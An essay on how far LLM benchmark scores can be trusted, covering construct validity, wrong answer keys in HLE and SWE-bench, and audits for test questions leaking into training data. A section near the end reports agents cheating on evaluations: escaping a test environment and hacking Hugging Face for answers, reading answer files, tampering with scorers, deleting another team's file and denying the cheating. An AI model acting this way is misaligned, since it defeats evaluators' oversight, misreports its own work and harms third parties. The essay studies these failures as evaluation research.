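Messick and Kane ask for an argument that connects a score to an ability. Making that argument requires knowing what the benchmark's designers meant to measure and why they thought their questions would measure it. Bean and colleagues checked how often designers explain this. They took 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. Many of these papers only used benchmarks to test a new technique, so the researchers screened them with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read papers in their own areas and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

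The experts filled in a questionnaire on each paper. For 46 papers, two experts did this independently, and on average they gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, so Bean and colleagues also calculated kappa, which is 0 if two reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The mean kappa was .524, which is moderate, but kappa was much lower for the questions behind the headline results.

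| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | .073 |
| Has a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition | .317 |
| Offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | .305 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | .146 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |

Two reviewers agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper defines its target at all, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. The 78.2% figure is therefore rough, and most of the others in the table are not much more reliable.

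### What the counts mean for claims about intelligence

Roughly a fifth of the papers don't define what they measure, so a reader can't tell whether a high score is evidence of intelligence. Contested definitions may be the bigger problem. Their reported share is 47.8%, but the counts in the review's appendix, 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, would put it at a little over half. Reasoning is the largest category that Bean and colleagues list, at 18.5% of benchmarks. Two teams can define reasoning clearly but differently, just as Chollet's definition of intelligence differs from Legg and Hutter's. A high score on one team's benchmark then shows little about the other team's construct.

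Benchmark designers seldom claim more than their own definitions support. The reviewers judged a paper's claims consistent with its definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18, and they agreed well with each other on this question (kappa .854). So the inference from a benchmark score to intelligence must mostly come from either a definition that was very broad from the start or how companies and readers later interpret the score.

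Nearly half of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed offer no evidence of validity, so readers can only judge whether the questions look right. The standard for counting as evidence was fairly low, since pointing out that the tasks reflected actual coding could be enough. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, which is the simplest way to get convergent evidence. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but according to their appendix, most of these are benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic, and only 23 made a comparison.

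The lack of statistics matters most when someone says that one model is smarter than another, since a small lead may be luck. Readers can estimate the random error themselves from the number of questions, but only the benchmark's developers can supply a missing definition.

The small share of complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-English request, seriously weakens claims that a model will be useful at work, but it weakens claims about intelligence less. Psychologists routinely test intelligence with artificial tasks, such as continuing number sequences. But an artificial task needs more supporting argument, because it doesn't resemble the performance people want to predict.

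### What a count of papers can't detect

The review by Bean and colleagues stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it can miss benchmarks that companies release themselves, which may include many of the ones people quote. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite a finding that most influential benchmarks were released as preprints without rigorous peer review. Bean and colleagues also recorded only what authors report, and a paper's discussion of validity, or lack of one, doesn't establish whether its test is good.

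Eriksson and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They started with Raji and colleagues' paper on the "everything" benchmark and followed citations from there. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. Because they looked for critics, we can't infer from their review how common these problems are, but it does show how a score can mislead. In one case, a model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it did so by detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A careful definition of "collapsed lung" would not have prevented this, because the problem was which images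 the dataset contained.

### Which questions get in

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is at hand, while only 17.1% used any random sampling. Their example is the AIME, a calculator-free exam whose numbers keep the arithmetic easy. Adding another ten years of AIME papers would reduce the random error in a model's score, but the score would be no better as a guide to arithmetic in general, because the new questions would have easy numbers too.

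Tests of general ability can't use random sampling because they have no population to draw from. Their designers can still state which kinds of task they want and choose questions to cover each kind. Of the benchmarks, 55.2% used this approach at least in part.

In the review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused items from earlier benchmarks, which makes it more likely that models have already trained on those items. Mistakes in the reused items also carry over to the new benchmark.

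Selecting questions for difficulty distorts scores in a different way. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI present in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors had to test each question on leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. The low scores at launch, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, were therefore partly due to this selection, as the designers acknowledge.

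This filter also favours questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one of them correctly appears to fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and that the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps only 190 of the sound questions but all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Expert reviewers then have to catch them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

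### How wrong keys cap a score

Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A model that is always right solves every sound item (a = 1) and never matches a wrong key (m = 0), so it scores 1 − e. This is the ceiling for correct answers alone. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have serious errors, which puts its ceiling above 98%. If 30% of the keys are wrong, the ceiling is 70%. Two models that solve 90% and 80% of the sound items, and never match a wrong key, would then score 63% and 56%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to seven. A model can score above the ceiling only by matching wrong keys, either because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote them or because it has learned the answer key.

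MMLU was an early case of a benchmark found to contain errors. Gema and colleagues re-checked part of it and released the result as MMLU-Redux. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) says their work showed that the errors were substantial enough to change the ranking of models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points to an inconsistency that still remained in one of MMLU-Redux's high-school mathematics questions.

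The harder tests that followed have more errors. The Decoder's figure for HLE comes from FutureHouse, which found that the published literature contradicts about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 71% in those subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 HLE physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer, which lowers the maximum to about 84%. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One on material fatigue assumes a limit of 10 million load cycles, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

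Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 HLE questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect the score, and many of the unsettled questions may be fine, so these counts don't show that three quarters of HLE is wrong. With the revised questions, the seven models in their main comparison gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points. The models' order stayed the same apart from one tie, but some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro to five. On the revised questions alone, Claude Opus 4.6 led under the old version and GPT-5.2 led under the new one, so the faults had lowered some models' scores more than others'.

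The team works at Alibaba, which makes two of the tested models, though the score of the one in this comparison rose no more than those of its rivals. A more serious worry is that models helped flag and check the revisions, which could have tilted the new version towards answers that models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions.

Land and Bikel set out to find benchmark errors using the results of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks. They fitted these results with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. More able test-takers are more likely to give the answer marked correct on a sound item, so Land and Bikel looked for items where more able models were less likely to do so. GPT-5.4, weighing the views of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had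 a wrong answer key. This method could miss mistakes that all strong models share. One of the faulty items asks about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer it marks as better includes the statement that women are expected to lead meetings. Land and Bikel also found errors from GSM8K in later benchmarks that had copied its questions.

### Software tests as answer keys

Coding benchmarks grade answers by running tests instead of checking them against a list. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and writes a fix, which has to pass tests that the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers rechecked 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently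 and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function with a particular name that the task description never mentions.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to these 138 tasks, which were the hard ones. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 can't be solved, a model can score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign of contamination.

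OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%. The top model therefore passed about 587 tasks, of which only about 512 could be sound, so it must have passed at least about 75 broken ones.

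This is possible because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. Their tests check too little of what the task requires, so an incomplete fix gets full marks. These faults raise m and push scores up, while overly strict tests push scores down, and the two effects can partly cancel out in the total. Models can also pass without writing a fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

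### Eight recommendations, and what has changed

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure it and nothing else, choose questions that represent the task, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to follow every recommendation, but ask designers to explain any they skip.

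Some recent practice fits this advice, although nothing shows that the review caused it. HLE keeps a set of questions private and reports a margin of error with each score. Its paper says that a high score would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence. OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-Bench Pro and asks for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

Epoch AI continues to correct FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. When it found faults in two problems in January 2026, it re-graded old answers to one and re-ran the stronger models on the other (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). By June it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, errors affected 42% of the problems, and fixing them raised scores but left the rankings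 broadly similar. Errors in HLE also distorted scores more than rankings.

Most of these repairs concern wrong answer keys and leaked questions, which outsiders can find by checking one item at a time. Designers have to supply the definitions and the arguments for validity themselves. Finding out whether more designers now do so would require a new count of benchmarks from 2025 and 2026.

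## Audits that look for test questions in training data

Leaked test questions are harder to find than errors in an answer key. A reader can find an error by working through the question, but the evidence of a leak is in the model's training data, which most companies keep private.

Most leaks are probably accidental, because developers gather training text from the public web, where benchmarks and discussions of them also appear. Deleting a benchmark's own files doesn't help much if its questions came from other public material. For example, training data that includes open-source projects may contain the fixes that SWE-bench requires. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about pictures, in its training data. They came mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and bulk collections of documents. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*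 (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers now often expand their training data with reworded copies of existing text, including any test questions in it.

Benchmark designers can make it less likely that test questions enter training data by accident. OpenAI recommends protecting test files with a password and asks developers to exclude files that contain canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that mark a file as unfit for training. A canary string doesn't help if someone copies a question without it.

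### Matching runs of words

The simplest audit looks for identical text. The auditor cuts each test question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words, so a 40-word question has 28 runs, and searches the training data for each one. The auditor flags any training document that contains a run, and the developer can delete that document before training. OpenAI used 13-word runs for GPT-3 and looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

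Searching for matching runs of words takes little enough computation to use on enormous datasets, and a long match is good evidence of a copy. But the required length is a compromise, because short runs flag harmless text, such as the standard instructions on an exam paper, while long ones miss copies with small changes. Changing one word in every 13 is enough to defeat the 13-word rule. GSM8K's problem about Beth and her cookies could become one about Omar, who packs four crates of two dozen oranges and divides them among 16 neighbours. The arithmetic and the answer are the same, but a word-matching filter would find nothing. Some questions are also too short to match, such as "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", which has only ten words.

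### Comparing meanings

To find reworded copies, auditors use an embedding model, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and around 0 if the passages are unrelated.

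High similarity between two vectors doesn't prove that the problems are the same. Two exercises about sorting names may have close vectors but need different solutions. So the auditor takes only the closest pairs, and a person or a language model reads them to decide whether the problems match.

Spiesberger and colleagues used this method to search the training data of Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. They looked for semantic duplicates of test items. A training example is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the two are worded differently. The researchers embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% random sample of the data from the main phase of training and all the data from the later phases, in which the model learns to follow instructions. The embedding took two days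 on eight high-end processors.

They then compared the text with four benchmarks. For the two that consist of programming problems, they took 100 close matches per problem from each of five training datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, classify every pair. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked whether the training example in each pair Flash had flagged supplied the method needed for the test problem.

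To check the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled as the same task. It did worse when the training example was a harder problem that included the test problem as a special case, missing 30.4% of such pairs for one benchmark and 16.5% for the other. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

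### What the search found

Every problem in the test set of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises for beginners, had at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. The same was true of 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set taken from programming competitions, and easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

A typical case is the list-flattening exercise, in which a program must turn a list that contains other lists, such as [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]], into the plain list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. MBPP's reference solution keeps a pile of lists still to unpack, removes items from it one at a time and reverses the result at the end. The training example uses different variable names and goes through the list in order, calling itself on each inner list and adding the result. The two programs do the same job, but a filter that looks for long runs of shared text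 would not match them.

Other duplicates are less similar to the test questions. One is in Chinese, and another calculates the volume of a sphere in C instead of Python. The C version gives volumes that are a quarter too small, because it writes 4/3 as a division of whole numbers, which C rounds down to 1. A model that copied the formula into Python would get the right answer, because Python keeps the fraction.

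The other two benchmarks were MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, and ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing resembling MuSR's murder mysteries, but they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in the data for the last phase of training. For the larger puzzles, the share was 70% or more. The Olmo team had published a ZebraLogic score for the model, and has since fixed the error. Ordinary word matching can catch verbatim copies like these, so probably nobody had checked this dataset against this benchmark.

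Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures for the programming problems lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. This seems right for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidate pairs were duplicates, far more than the judge's false alarms could account for.

The CodeForces figure of 75.9% is less secure, and the true share of problems with a duplicate in the searched text could be lower. The search compared 468 problems with 500 candidates each, or about 234,000 pairs, and the two judges confirmed 1,150 of them, roughly one in 200. If the judges wrongly accepted one pair in 200, that alone could produce a result of this size, and a check on 190 pairs is too small to rule out that error rate. Most of the duplicates are probably real, however. About 15% of them repeat the test problem nearly word for word, and 28.4% of problems had a duplicate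 as their single closest match, which random errors would be unlikely to produce.

### How the standard filters did

Spiesberger and colleagues also took the duplicates they had confirmed and ran developers' publicly described filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52% | 0.27% |
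| GPT-3's 13-word rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates what the filters can catch, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and had probably removed some of the copies that word matching catches most easily. Still, a developer who reports removing test questions with one of these methods has shown only that few close copies remain.

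### Is a semantic duplicate a leak?

Training on half of ZebraLogic and then publishing a ZebraLogic score is indefensible, but it is harder to say what is wrong with training on a common programming exercise such as flattening a list. A person who had practised that exercise in a programming course would not be cheating on MBPP. The 100% figure may therefore reflect how ordinary MBPP's problems are more than any failure by the Olmo team. An MBPP score is still decent evidence that a model can write common routines, but it is poor evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar ones, an ability closer to what people mean by intelligence.

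Most of the CodeForces duplicates, 63.2%, share only the solving algorithm with the test item and have a different problem statement. Human competitors also practise on old problems, and part of their skill is recognising a known algorithm in a new problem. A model that has seen the algorithm may still have much to work out, as one MBPP pair shows. The test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. The training example asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 makes them the same problem, but the model has to find that substitution, which is arguably the hardest part of the item. It makes sense to call this pair a duplicate if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can invent an algorithm, but the training example is fair preparation if the benchmark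 is meant to test whether a model can apply one.

### Testing a closed model's memory

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, but they can test whether a model has memorized a benchmark. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it explained why it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the bug report, the reference fix and the tests, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, adapting its prompts along the way. A judge model rated how much each model's answers revealed about the task beyond what it had been given. When the rating was high, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't given the answer away.

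All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the exact change and its line numbers. The published example from GPT-5.2 is less convincing. GPT-5 had hinted that the software shouldn't query a database when the username is missing, and most programmers could guess a fix that stops early in that case. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which was in the real fix but not in the hint.

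OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the test shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark but not how much. OpenAI also ran the test on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and weaker signs of memorization, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. This difference makes it less likely that the models were just good at guessing.

Memory tests can miss a lot of contamination. A model may be unable to recite a question it trained on, or the tester may not have found the prompt that would make it do so. Semantic duplicates are an even bigger problem, because these tests usually depend on the model reproducing exact text. A model that learned to flatten lists from the training example described above would have no memory of MBPP to reproduce.

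### What developers disclose

Developers know what is in their training data but publish little about it. In nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, every method that a developer named looks for runs of matching words, from 10 words long for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Google mentions a check based on meaning for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't explain it. Newer releases either don't discuss the subject or refer readers to older documents. The ZebraLogic copies were found only because the Allen Institute published Olmo 3's training data. They don't show that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than models whose data outsiders can't search.

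Anthropic described its audit in unusual detail in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model. One of the benchmarks was CharXiv Reasoning, which asks questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic selected questions with distinctive answers, searched its whole pretraining dataset for exact matches, and confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were there. It had filtered out the benchmark's images, but the text remained.

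Anthropic reported the CharXiv score anyway, because of a further check. Staff altered 100 of the questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that had memorised the answers should do worse on the new version. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on it, and Anthropic concluded that contamination probably contributed little to the score. This is good evidence against simple memorisation, but a model that has trained on questions about a chart may also get better at reading that chart, or charts in general, which would help with both versions. The new questions may also have been slightly easier, although staff tried to keep the difficulty the same. Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro result because it could not write enough comparable variants.

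OpenAI and Anthropic came to different conclusions about SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI concluded that gains on it increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Anthropic also found signs of memorization but continued to report scores. It had a Claude model compare each tested model's fix with the reference fix and estimate the probability that the tested model had reproduced it from memory. At its reference setting, Anthropic used these estimates to remove 8–15% of the problems from each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, and removing the problems reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points on any of the three versions.

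So memorised fixes probably don't explain most of the improvement between those two Claude models, but memorisation could still have raised the total score. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them. Some of those tasks may be easier than OpenAI thought, but a model can also pass a faulty task if it remembers one small fact. In one of them, the tests require a setting named "edit_only" that the bug report doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew about this setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model with that knowledge could write the rest of the fix itself, and comparing its fix with the reference fix might not reveal the memorisation.

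### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access or control of a computer can also get the answers while taking the test. Copying solutions from project records on SWE-Bench Pro was one example. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This affects the score much as contamination does, but the evidence is in the record of the run, so an auditor doesn't need the training data.

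Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't measure how many answers a model looked up on a capability benchmark. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing other boundaries, as when an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

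*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a larger study by the security company Dreadnode, which ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and examined every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, while others read the answer from files on the testing system. Explicit warnings reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating. One by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the records examined. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

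Because the cheating is visible in the records, auditors can recalculate the score without it. The recalculated score of 26.1% may understate ability, since a model that looked up an answer might have been able to find it without cheating, but readers can compare the two scores.

### From a leak to a score

An audit of training data can show that a question was available to the model, but it can't provide a corrected score, because the model may have learned nothing from the question or may have been able to solve it anyway. Scoring only the questions that weren't leaked isn't reliable either. The leaked questions may be easier than the others, as on CodeForces, and practice on them may also have helped the model with the others.

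Olmo 3's results on ZebraLogic show how hard it is to measure how much a leak raised a score. The model scored 18% after the first phase of its later training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. The third phase's data included the copied puzzles, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on them probably caused the last 4.5-point rise. But the score had already risen by more than ten points in the second phase, and they found no copies or semantic duplicates of the puzzles in that phase's data. General improvement could therefore explain some or all of the final rise. To separate the two effects, someone would have to repeat the third phase without the copies. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran controlled experiments with other training data, semantic duplicates raised scores substantially on some benchmarks but hardly at all on ZebraLogic.

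## Experiments on how much leaked questions raise scores

The effect of a leak on a score depends on how many items leaked and on how much better the model does on them than it would have done otherwise. Let p be the share of items that leaked, a the model's accuracy without the leak, and b its accuracy on the leaked items. Then

score = (1 − p) × a + p × b

If a fifth of a benchmark's items have leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 60% that gets 95% on the leaked items scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%, seven points too high. The excess is the leaked fraction times the difference between the model's accuracy on leaked items and its true accuracy, so it shrinks as models improve. The same leak adds one point to the score of a model whose true accuracy is 90%. A seven-point excess can change a ranking, because the 60% model would now beat a 65% model that hadn't trained on the leaked items.

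The usual correction is to score only the items that auditors did not find in the training data. In this example, this recovers the true 60%. Outsiders can seldom make this correction because most models come with no public figures on the overlap between training and test data (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, *Position*, 2025).

A harsher method is to mark every leaked question wrong. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for four base models, meaning models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, reproducing 80.1% of GSM8K. Marking those questions wrong lowers its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%.

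The 17.2% is a lower bound, since under this rule even a model that could solve every problem without relying on memory would get only 19.9%. The usual correction scores only the questions that the model did not reproduce. ERNIE earned its 17.2 points on that 19.9% of the test, so it got about 86% of those questions right, only five points below its original score. But a model that can recite four fifths of a test has probably trained on the rest too, in which case 86% is too high. Even if the remaining questions were absent from training, the usual correction would work only if practice on the leaked questions didn't help with the others.

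### Practice that helps with other questions

Spiesberger and colleagues tested that assumption by creating leaks themselves. They split each of three benchmarks into random halves, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on one half, and tested it on both. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on a finished model. Some runs used exact copies of the test questions, and others used semantic duplicates that the researchers had generated. Each training question came with a worked solution by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model.

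The first three columns of figures below show accuracies in per cent, as reported by Spiesberger and colleagues. The last two are calculated from those accuracies and are in percentage points.

| Benchmark and training material | Before | Practised half | Other half | Rise in total score | Part the usual correction removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 21.6 | 0.3 |
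| MuSR, least similar duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 21.7 | none |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

On ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the practised puzzles and by 6.5 on the others, raising the score on the whole test from 36.9% to 45.9%. An auditor who knew exactly which 500 puzzles had leaked would discard them and report 43.4%. This correction would remove 2.5 of the 9 points of inflation and leave 6.5 in the score. The split is approximate, because each half has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On MuSR, the correction would remove almost none of the inflation. It works reasonably well only for exact copies of MBPP, where the model seems to have learned the answers to particular exercises.

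The 6.5 points are inflation only if the model did not get better at what the test is meant to measure. A pupil who practises on half of an exam's past papers will usually do better on the other half, and may have learned the subject, the examiners' habits, or both. Spiesberger and colleagues call gains "shallow generalisation" when they extend to unpractised items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. To check for this, they gave each fine-tuned model a second test from a similar field.

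Two of these second tests could hardly have detected an improvement. For MuSR, the researchers used TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would earn about 24%. Those puzzles could still be too hard for a model that had improved a good deal. For ZebraLogic, they used ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI. A model could get better at logic puzzles without getting better at school science. Scores on both tests stayed flat. MBPP had a better counterpart in HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, of which Olmo 3 could already solve 55.3%. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, it solved 67.0%, so in the one case with a suitable control, the model seems to have become better at programming. The experiments give stronger evidence that practice on some of a benchmark's questions raises scores on the others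 than that the improvement is limited to that benchmark.

Other features of the design make it hard to apply the figures to ordinary leaks. Claude's worked solutions may have taught Olmo 3 how to approach a type of problem, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that a better teacher produced larger gains on MuSR. A question copied from a web page often comes with an answer but no worked solution. Olmo 3 had also trained on about half of ZebraLogic before the experiment began, so many puzzles in the "other half" were not new to it. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and those that the researchers had shuffled, reworded and given new subject matter lowered accuracy by almost nine points, perhaps because the altered puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the test.

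Training on examples that only share a topic with the test items is not enough to produce the gains. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the examples from its own training data that were closest to the test items without being duplicates, its MuSR and MBPP scores hardly changed, and its ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%.

### A more realistic dose

Half a benchmark with model solutions is a large amount of leaked material, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how many duplicates training data would naturally contain. Among the 0.1% of training examples closest to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates of it, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of the 125 questions in one half of the benchmark. They trained three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters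 on this mixture and, for comparison, on the 10,000 clean examples.

After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the practised questions and 10 to 11 points higher on the others. The evidence is stronger for the two models from Alibaba's Qwen series than for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 showed no difference on the other questions after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the clean copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

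Each question had a realistic number of duplicates, but one training example in twenty came from a single benchmark. The duplication rate also came from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widespread, while Olmo 3's own training data contained no duplicates of MuSR that the researchers could find. The extra 10 or 11 points are therefore a fair estimate for a benchmark that has leaked as thoroughly as MBPP and whose duplicates are in the fine-tuning data. A benchmark with unusual questions may not have this problem.

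### Leaks that training erases

Fine-tuning comes near the end of training, so the model sees little new material afterward that could displace what it has just learned. Many accidental leaks happen earlier, during pretraining, the main phase of training, when the model reads enormous amounts of general text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text with questions from seven benchmarks inserted. They repeated some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 out of the data.

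The effect was large when the researchers followed the Chinchilla rule, a guideline of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of the questions it had not seen in training, 68% of those it had seen 4 times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. But developers now usually train on far more text than the rule suggests. For a small model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, seeing questions 12 times raised accuracy on them by 18 percentage points. When the researchers trained the same model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the advantage was too small to detect. In another run, they put all the copies into one early stretch of training, then continued with text that contained none of the questions. After five times the Chinchilla amount of this text, even the questions repeated 144 times gave no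 advantage.

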